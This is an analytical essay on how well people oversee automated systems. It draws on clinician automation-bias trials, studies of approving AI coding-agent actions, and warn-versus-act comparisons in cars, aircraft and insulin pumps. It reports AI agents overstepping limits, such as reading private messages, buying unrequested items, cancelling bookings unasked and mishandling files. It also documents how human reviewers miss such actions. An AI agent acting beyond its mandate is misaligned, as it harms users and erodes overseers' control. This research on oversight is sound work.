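There is little evidence that training reviewers is enough to make them catch bad recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model if they wished. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three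 of the six cases. Average accuracy was 84.9% with the ordinary suggestions and 73.3% with the planted errors. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases fell by an average of about 23 points. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped, but it does show that errors in the suggestions can still mislead trained physicians.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study that measured trust separately from behaviour. 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 fictional cases, and the AI's recommendation was wrong in 11 of them. After each case, they learned whether the AI had been right and won or lost points accordingly. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of 680 correct ones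 (84%).

The nurses also rated the wrong recommendations lower on trust, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. As a group, they sensed that something was wrong but still accepted half. These are averages over different people and cases, so they don't show that any particular nurse doubted a recommendation and accepted it anyway. Diagnosis isn't most nurses' job, so people who diagnose for a living might do better. In 50 instances nobody answered before time ran out, and Choudhury and colleagues counted those as rejections. Without them, acceptance of wrong recommendations rises to 52%.

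### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software, and for most of its history it asked the user before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people answer those requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

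Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, which uses an AI classifier to screen each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and let through six that testers had refused. Both the testers and auto mode let 110 commands through.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a sign of approval fatigue. Some of the drop may occur because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the late group. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers already missed five out of six dangerous commands early in a session.

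Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to support making auto mode the standard setting in August 2026. The testers worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects. People protecting their own company's database would presumably check more carefully, but the difference would have to be very large to close a 75-point gap. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so interpreting the 89% also requires knowing how often the check stops safe work.

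In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's single permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of requests deserved a refusal. People evidently do engage with some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But a person can reject a plan simply because she would rather do the job another way, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans.

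Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may turn on auto mode for different kinds of work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would shift if the flagging system picked up more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

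Reviewers did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. The prompts described each action in plain language, which must have helped. Some of the seven were arguably welcome, so allowing them was not necessarily a lapse. Most participants, for example, let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

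A harmful self-change is often less obvious than a dangerous command. A new sentence in an agent's instructions can read well and still, like many of the rules that Tayebati and colleagues' program rejected, fix one failure while causing others. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 36 programmers worked with an agent that wrote short Python functions. In a third of the tasks, the function contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The study's instructions said plainly that the tests covered only basic functionality.

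The programmers resolved the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so a reviewer's confidence would have been almost useless as a warning. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and the six beginners 17%. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

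### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users let an agent run without manual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. New users interrupt about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users interrupt about 9%.

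In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users replace approval with monitoring, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the rise in interruptions as small. The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still interrupt fewer than one turn in ten.

Some of the rise in interruptions probably also occurs because a user who approves every action can say no at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Not every interruption catches a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up.

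Monitoring of this kind doesn't carry over well to self-changes. A developer can watch a command run and stop it, but a new sentence in the airline agent's instructions keeps affecting its behavior for months, including when nobody is watching. To stop that, someone has to notice the effects and remove the sentence.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who said they reviewed their agents' code carefully didn't necessarily review the agents' actions carefully. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't make up for it with more safeguards. Among developers who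 had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, against 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review.

Developers reported these habits themselves, and approving a harmless action without close review is sensible. Respondents were more cautious about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files (21% often approved this without close review) than about letting it go online (36%).

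A reviewer's skill may also fade. Sánchez describes a study of four endoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In procedures without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted AI detection and in 22.4% afterward. The study is a simple before-and-after comparison over a few months, so other changes could explain the drop. If the effect is real, a maintainer who only approves drafts might lose the ability to judge them.

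### Why reviewers miss bad recommendations

Habit is the usual explanation for why reviewers miss bad recommendations, and the decline over Anthropic's sessions supports it. But habit can't explain the nurses' results, because they saw only 21 cases and learned after each one whether the AI had been wrong.

Perhaps bad recommendations are simply too rare for people to keep looking for them. The experiments allow a rough comparison.

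| Reviewers | How many recommendations were bad | Share of bad ones caught |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez) | 12 of 50 | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Nurses and physicians (Choudhury and colleagues) | 11 of 21 | 50% |
| People supervising an assistant's every action (Yan) | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Programmers with hidden defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 2 of 6, and 2 more with visible failures | 39% |
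| Paid testers with a dangerous command (Anthropic) | 1 per session | 14% |

The testers met the fewest bad requests and caught the smallest share, as this explanation predicts. But the tasks differ in too many other ways for the table to prove it, and Yan's experiment contains some evidence against it. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself, all of them routine, and passed the other ten to the participant. Seven of those ten were overreach, yet participants blocked only 53.9% of them, no better than the people who saw all 18 actions. Even so, bad changes are likely to be rarer in a real approval queue than in most of these experiments, so a catch rate of 50% or 60% is probably optimistic.

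Checking also takes time. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 30 pharmacists comparing photographs of pills with reference images. The pharmacists looked at the photographs for longer when the AI's advice was wrong.

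Sánchez hypothesizes that the effort needed to check AI advice may explain why it helps doctors with some tasks and not others. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found in screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. In a trial with 50 physicians and difficult written cases, access to the language model GPT-4 made no clear difference to their scores (76% with it and 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. A doctor can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as reaching one. The hypothesis fits the second trial's result, since reviewers who can't tell good advice from bad will fail to use some of the good advice.

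Finally, the request may not contain what a person needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. Incident reports leave out cases where a vague prompt did no damage, so they can't be used to estimate how much clearer prompts would help, and the nurses made errors even though their cases were easy to read.

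### What helps

If people scrutinize plans more than single actions, a designer might ask them to make fewer, larger decisions. The main evidence for this, the 39% rejection rate for plans, is indirect. Yan's experiment tested asking less often more directly, with discouraging results. Letting a model handle routine actions cut the prompts from 18 to 10 but did not improve the blocking rate. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They answered about 11 prompts each and blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they could have stopped. But participants asked to approve every action spent less than two and a half minutes on all their decisions, so there was little fatigue to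 relieve.

Larger decisions can also let errors through. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in its details. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Suppose the airline's system saved up its proposals and presented ten edits every Friday. The maintainer might well read them more carefully than ten separate pop-ups. But if she read only a summary, she could approve one bad edit along with nine good ones.

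Showing the reviewer evidence has produced mixed results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by looking at the finished output alone. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. The diffs may not be the cause, since careful developers may be more likely both to inspect them and to scrutinize risky actions.

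In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned a web-browsing agent's record of its work. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. The 12 people who tried both versions judged 77% of answers correctly with the new one and 73% with the old, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants. When they found an error, they found it faster with the new version (230 seconds instead of 271). But when they missed one, they were more confident with the new version that the answer was right (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

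The green ticks beside the requirements may be partly to blame. They reflected the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick. Evidence from a source other than the agent looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, three of them with planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial didn't test the accuracy score and the traffic light separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed,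 but only the traffic light showed physicians which cases to check more closely.

The form of an explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, reports that radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Extra information can slow reviewers down. The pharmacists in Tsai and colleagues' trial spent longer on the photographs when the display included the AI's uncertainty.

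The airline could get useful evidence by re-running past conversations with the new sentence in place, as Tayebati and colleagues did with their rules. The maintainer could then see side effects that she would probably not foresee from the sentence alone.

Another proposal is for reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the machine's. The maintainer would read the failed conversations and note what she would change before opening the draft. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it here is thin. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes an exercise in which 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy improved, which is evidence that the chatbot helped them. But because all the students made a ranking first, the exercise doesn't show whether doing so protected them from the chatbot's mistakes.

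An organization can also test reviewers by occasionally adding a bad proposal to the queue and telling the reviewer afterward whether she caught it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers saw their results halfway through the session, and their success rate on hidden defects rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Everyone got this feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the gain. Any benefit from seeing a failure may also be short-lived. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though only six people contributed to the second figure. The nurses got feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

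Planted cases are better justified as a way of measuring reviewers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect errors, rather than whether an approval button exists, and an airline can't do that without knowing which proposals are bad. The publishing tool would have to keep planted sentences from going live, much as Anthropic's test never ran the dangerous command. A useful estimate would also take a fair number of cases. If the maintainer saw one a month and caught six of the twelve in a year, her true catch rate could be from about 21% to 79%. Around 100 cases, perhaps pooled across several reviewers, would narrow that to roughly ten points either way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures. A company that planted cases in its own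 queue would learn how its staff perform on the changes they review.

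## What changes when the machine acts instead of warning

An actuating design gives up the protection of a human reviewer, who could miss half of the bad recommendations and still stop the other half. In return, good changes no longer have to wait for somebody to notice them, agree with them and carry them out. Comparisons of warning and acting machines with much the same sensors, in cars, aircraft and insulin pumps, give some idea of how much this helps. Like the hospital trials, they bear on self-change only by analogy.

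### Brakes and steering

Forward collision warning alerts a driver who is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if a crash looks imminent. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues compared US cars that had only the warning, both systems, or neither. The study came out of PARTS, a partnership in which eight carmakers and the US Department of Transportation share data through the non-profit MITRE. The researchers matched police reports from 13 states with equipment records for 47 million vehicles.

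Cars with only a warning ran into the back of another vehicle 16% less often than cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking, and cars with both did so 49% less often. Such crashes that injured someone were 19% less frequent with the warning alone and 53% less frequent with both. The most serious crashes were 42% less frequent with both, but there were too few cases to tell whether the warning alone helped.

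Aukema and colleagues didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they compared how often cars of each type struck another vehicle from behind with how often another vehicle struck them from behind. A system that monitors the road ahead should have no effect on how often a car gets hit from behind, so those hits indicate how much time such cars spend in traffic. The comparison wasn't randomized, but the researchers adjusted for the vehicle model, the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other differences.

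False braking, the main drawback of automatic braking, can distort this stand-in. A false warning briefly irritates the driver, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The study would count that crash as evidence of time spent in traffic, so false braking would make the system look more effective than it is. Aukema and colleagues did not examine whether cars with automatic braking have more front-to-rear crashes of this kind, leaving that for later work.

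The bias is probably small. If automatic braking made a car 5% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction in the crashes it is meant to prevent would be about 46% instead of 49%. Cars with automatic braking would have to be hit from behind about 65% more often for the bias to explain its whole advantage over a warning. But any extra crashes would still do harm, and police reports don't include the times when a car braked unnecessarily and wasn't hit.

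MITRE's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the 2025 follow-up, covers 98 million vehicles. The effect of automatic braking rose from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models. Systems that brake for pedestrians and cyclists cut crashes with them by 9%, an effect the earlier study could not detect. An estimate of an acting system's effect can therefore go out of date within a few years, because the system can improve without any improvement in the driver.

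The result for steering is much weaker. Cars with lane-departure warning alone had 3% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, with a margin of error from a 2% increase to an 8% reduction. Cars with lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back, had 8% fewer, with a margin from a 5% to a 12% reduction. Automatic steering probably prevented more crashes than warning alone, but the two ranges overlap, and the gain is about five percentage points, compared with 33 for braking.

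Part of the reason may be that drivers turn off systems that annoy them, and an actuating system can't protect anyone while it is off. Aukema and colleagues knew which systems each car had but not whether drivers had them on, and they cite evidence that drivers may turn lane systems off half the time. Drivers leave automatic braking on much more often, perhaps because they seldom notice it until they need it.

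Speed also matters more in braking than in most self-changes. A driver who hears a warning may have a second or two to respond, and some of the benefit of automatic braking must come from removing that delay. The airline's maintainer has more time. If she reads the proposed confirmation sentence after lunch, the agent will cancel a few more bookings unasked in the meantime, and the airline can probably reinstate most of them. The case for applying the change automatically is stronger if she is away for two weeks, or if the agent is doing something much worse.

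### Pilots, autopilots and advisories

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When it calculates that another aircraft is a threat, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control vertical speed. Pilots are supposed to obey at once. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, checked whether they do, using a year of radar recordings from busy airspace in central and western Europe. Published figures for correct responses range from 38% to 58.7%, and nearly all of the difference comes from how the responses were scored.

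Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) report in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* that the first public edition of the assessment, in October 2020, used what they now call Method A. This method compares an aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed required. FlightGlobal reported from that edition that pilots had flown 38% of 1,184 advisories correctly after eight seconds. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, associations of pilots and air traffic controllers added that pilots had flown 34% in the opposite direction.

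Critics objected that eight seconds may not be long enough. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. In the standard model of a pilot's response, the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates steadily at a quarter of gravity. After eight seconds, a pilot who did that would still be climbing at about 550 feet a minute, and could count as flying in the wrong direction under Method A.

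The second edition, in February 2021, removed some duplicate encounters and added Method B, which checks whether the aircraft has changed its vertical speed as much as it could have by then. The method also allows for errors in the radar data. The 58.7% in Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* comes from the April 2021 edition.

| Responses after eight seconds | Correct | Too weak | None, opposite or excessive |
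|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (Michalski and Drozdowski) | 37.9% | 23.9% | 38.2% |
| Method B (Michalski and Drozdowski) | 55.0% | 31.4% | 13.5% |
| Figures that Airbus quotes, time not stated | 58.7% | 29.8% | 11.5% |

The Airbus figures resemble those from Method B. The remaining gap of about four points might exist because Airbus used only the airline results, since airline pilots complied better than crews of business jets, cargo aircraft and military aircraft, but this is a guess. After 12 seconds, the two methods give similar results, 55.1% and 53.7%. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends Method B, which seems to measure pilots more fairly. Even by that measure, pilots fall short in more than four cases out of ten.

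Pilots responded worst to advisories to climb or descend, flying no more than a third of them correctly, whichever method Michalski and Drozdowski used and however long they waited. Responses to these advisories also seem to affect safety. In the close encounters they examined using Method A, the aircraft passed 407 feet apart vertically on average when pilots correctly followed an instruction to descend, and 60 feet apart when they did the opposite. These averages come from only four and two encounters, respectively.

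Some pilots have a reason for not complying. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarizes a survey of 3,800 pilots, who reported that 15% of advisories were not followed, mainly because the crew could see the other aircraft. The radar figures are much higher, perhaps because pilots remember a slow or weak response as compliance. Human knowledge that the machine lacks, such as a sighting of the other aircraft, supports an advisory-only design only if it is usually right. FlightGlobal reports that the pilots' association IFALPA warns crews not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one on the display.

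An autopilot can fly the advisory instead. On Airbus aircraft with this function, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed slightly inside the required range, then heads back toward the selected altitude once the danger has passed. This is close to an opt-out default on the ladder of designs, since the aircraft manoeuvres unless the pilots take over, which they can do at any time. In an Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories.

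The 91% shows that pilots accept the function, but not how well the autopilot flies the advisories or how far apart the aircraft pass. It is also the manufacturer's own figure and may rest on few cases. EUROCONTROL's recordings contain 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours. At that rate, 130,000 long flights would produce perhaps 150 advisories. An autopilot that reacts immediately and aims for the right speed should beat a 55% success rate, but Airbus doesn't report what share of advisories autopilots fly correctly.

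Airbus has also reduced the need for advisories. About 65% of those in EUROCONTROL's recordings were instructions to level off, and many of these occur because TCAS has no data showing that an aircraft is about to level off anyway. A newer autopilot function slows the climb or descent earlier if another aircraft is near, which often prevents the advisory. The airline could do something similar by making the booking system require a "yes" before any cancellation, which would leave no unconfirmed cancellations to correct.

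### Insulin doses

Insulin pumps allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can randomize the patients. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues followed 168 people who used a pump and a continuous glucose sensor. Fifty-six patients received the sensor's readings and decided what to do. For the other 112, software used the readings to adjust the insulin automatically, although patients still had to request doses for meals.

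Patients with the automatic system had their glucose in the target range 71% of the time, up from 61% before the trial. The other patients stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. One patient with the automatic system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin. Nobody in the other group did, but one case is too few to show which system is safer. Much of the benefit probably comes from the software's ability to make small corrections all night, since no patient could act on that many recommendations.

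Software that only recommends can also do well when decisions are infrequent. *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri, Battelino and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomized 108 insulin pump users aged 10 to 21 to receive dose adjustments every three weeks, guided by either software or specialist physicians. Glucose was in range 50.2% of the time with the software and 51.6% with the physicians, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard for the software being no worse.

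The 71% from one trial and the 50% from the other are not comparable, because the patients differed and Nimri's trial compared two sources of advice rather than advice with action. The trials also involved different kinds of decision. Automatic delivery chooses the next small dose, and a mistake soon shows up in the sensor readings. The recommendations in Nimri's trial changed settings that controlled the pump for weeks, which is closer to adding a sentence to an agent's instructions. Neither trial tested whether software should change such settings without approval.

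### When the automation breaks down

All of these comparisons average over cases in which the machine mostly worked. Other researchers have studied how people cope when it stops working. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose doubts about levels of automation came up earlier, direct much of their criticism at a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, which describe how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to carrying out the action.

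The meta-analysis used ranks because the experiments measured things too different to average directly. Suppose an experiment tests three aids. The analyst ranks them by degree of automation and then by how well people performed with them, treating two aids as tied if the difference in performance wasn't statistically significant. A rank correlation of +1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, −1 means it got worse with every step, and 0 means it had no consistent direction. The meta-analysis calculated a correlation for each experiment and averaged them.

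While the automation worked, more of it was associated with better performance on the main task (+0.51, from 16 experiments). When it failed completely and people had to do the task by hand again, having had more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34, from nine). People with more automation also tended to have less situation awareness, an understanding of what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next (−0.29, from 11). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect because a taller tree has further to fall.

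These correlations measure how consistently performance changed as automation increased, not how much it changed. A correlation of −0.34 could arise even if every loss were trivial. Of the nine experiments that included a breakdown, five found that more automation worsened performance, and the others found little effect or a slight benefit. An airline can't tell from the ranks whether the better routine performance is worth the worse recovery, because that depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm each failure does.

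To find where the losses begin, the meta-analysis also looked separately at six experiments in which the less automated aid only analysed information and the more automated one also chose an action. The correlation between automation and performance was +0.68 in routine operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The suggested explanation is that people who no longer choose actions themselves lose some of the understanding they need to take over.

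If so, a system that recommends one specific action is past the line, even if a person makes every change. Most of the advisory-only designs on the ladder do this. To stay on the safer side of the line, the airline's system would have to report that the agent had cancelled 14 bookings without a "yes" and leave the maintainer to decide what to do. She would lose the convenience of a draft, but she would have to think about whether the fault lay in the instructions, the tools or the code.

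The evidence for the line is weaker than the −0.90 figure suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same laboratory in Berlin. The meta-analysis also singled out these experiments after the main analysis, while looking for explanations of the differences between studies. The line is a reasonable hypothesis about where people stop practising judgement, but two experiments are too few to establish where it lies.

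### Three aids for the same job

One of the two Berlin experiments directly tested the difference between warning and acting. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the cabin stable by hand until the repair was finished. A quarter of them never had an aid. The rest worked without help for a 40-minute block, then with one of three aids for three blocks, and then without help again.

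All three aids gave the same diagnosis. One gave only the diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated aid carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. Even the most automated aid counts as "approval required" on the ladder, so the experiment compares different kinds of help under human control and doesn't include an aid that acted without asking.

| Aid | Left to the student | Time to identify a fault | Time oxygen was out of range | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
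|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | Choosing and carrying out the actions | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | Carrying out the actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, with actions carried out on approval | Confirming the plan | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

Students using the most automated aid had the best routine results. They identified faults about eight seconds faster than the other students, although all the aids gave the same diagnosis. They seem to have saved the time by checking less. For the most complex faults, where a proper check meant trying something and watching the effect, they skipped more of the checking steps than the other students.

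Near the end of the third block with an aid, after 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one. Between 36% and 50% of the students in each group followed it, while only one of the 14 students without an aid got that fault wrong. Automation bias appeared with all three aids, and Manzey and colleagues found no sign that it grew with the degree of automation, but with 14 students in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up.

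The students had been told to check, and most did. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. They spent no longer on those readings than they had when the aid was right, while students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspect that some of the 11 looked without taking in what they saw. A log of the maintainer opening the relevant conversations before approving an edit would be weak evidence that she had checked the edit.

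Only students who had used the most automated aid, which carried out the actions itself, had trouble resuming manual work. After returning to manual control, they kept the oxygen in range slightly less well than they had at the start, while students who had used the other aids did better than at the start, presumably because of practice. The effect was weak and became statistically significant when Manzey and colleagues pooled the other two groups. It was also limited to stabilizing the system, the part of the job that the most automated aid had taken over. All the groups continued to improve at diagnosing faults by hand.

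This suggests that people lose the skills they stop using rather than their competence in general. A maintainer who approves ready-made edits may still be able to tell what is wrong with an agent but become slow at writing and testing a fix. The finding also doesn't fit the proposed line very well, because the aid that recommended actions was already past that line, yet the students who used the aid returned to working by hand without trouble.

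Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether more automation makes people check less. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, people were better at manual work after using an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than after using one that only recommended actions, apparently because they used the time before the veto deadline to check the diagnosis.

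That result is encouraging for opt-out defaults, since a fixed delay removes the reward for approving quickly. But the delay also changed the time pressure, and participants improved with practice during the study, so it isn't clear what produced the benefit. The students also had nothing else to do during the veto window, unlike a maintainer who gets an email saying that a change will go live tomorrow at noon.

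Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated aid, to see how experience changes reliance. A failure of the aid affected the students more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses did. This gives some support to planting bad proposals in the maintainer's queue, since the maintainer can then experience a failure without the organization waiting for a real one.

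### Does the trade-off hold in real work?

Jamieson and Skraaning think the lumberjack effect may apply only to students doing simple tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who weren't students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation helped routine performance in one of the four, hurt it in another and made no difference in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found an effect on it.

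In an experiment with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, more automated procedures made no difference to routine performance or workload. Situation awareness improved, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it should decline. Operators with years of training may use the attention that automation frees to follow the plant as a whole, whereas students who have known a system for a day know less about what to look for.

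This is a good argument against assuming that more automation always reduces people's understanding, but it is much weaker evidence about how people cope with breakdowns. Of the five experiments with participants other than students, including the nuclear one, only one measured how well people took over after a failure. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of the degree of automation, but one null result isn't enough to show that experts take over equally well at any degree of automation.

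The meta-analysis had already addressed part of the objection by comparing experiments on experts with the rest. It reported that expertise didn't change the trade-off, but it included only three experiments on experts, too few to be likely to reveal a difference. Sarter and Schroeder's study is a better reply. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists it only as a case where automation improved routine performance, but the study tested commercial pilots in a realistic simulator, and wrong advice hurt their performance more when the aid was more automated.

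David Kaber's defence of levels of automation prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's paper. He concedes that results conflict, but argues that the levels are useful and that designers should keep them until they have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, and that lacking a replacement is no reason to keep trusting it. They seem right when the prediction is about safety.

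A complex system may not have a single degree of automation. Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of cockpit automation and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale. An agent that updates its memory automatically, asks before it edits its instructions and can't change its code doesn't fit one either, so each permission needs its own evidence.

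Two 2025 experiments from the University of Western Australia test the effect again with simulated air traffic control. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students watch for aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. For half of the students, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, some of which would pass safely. For the other half, it automatically sent one of the aircraft to a new altitude. The automation missed six of the 30 conflicts in each group.

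Compared with students who had to judge the highlighted pairs themselves, students whose automation acted made fewer unnecessary interventions but took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. That delay can matter a great deal in air traffic control, but it wouldn't in most self-changes. The more relevant result for self-changes is that these students didn't clearly resolve fewer of the missed conflicts. However, they were watching a screen for failures that came about twice every half hour, and few maintainers of a self-changing agent will have such regular practice.

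The other experiment complicates the idea that warnings keep people alert. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure Detection*, gave 192 participants highlighting, automatic resolution or both, and made the automation fail once. When it failed, participants who had only highlighting, which pointed things out but did not act, had a miss rate 42 percentage points higher than participants who had only automatic resolution. They had apparently come to treat the highlights as a complete list of where to look.

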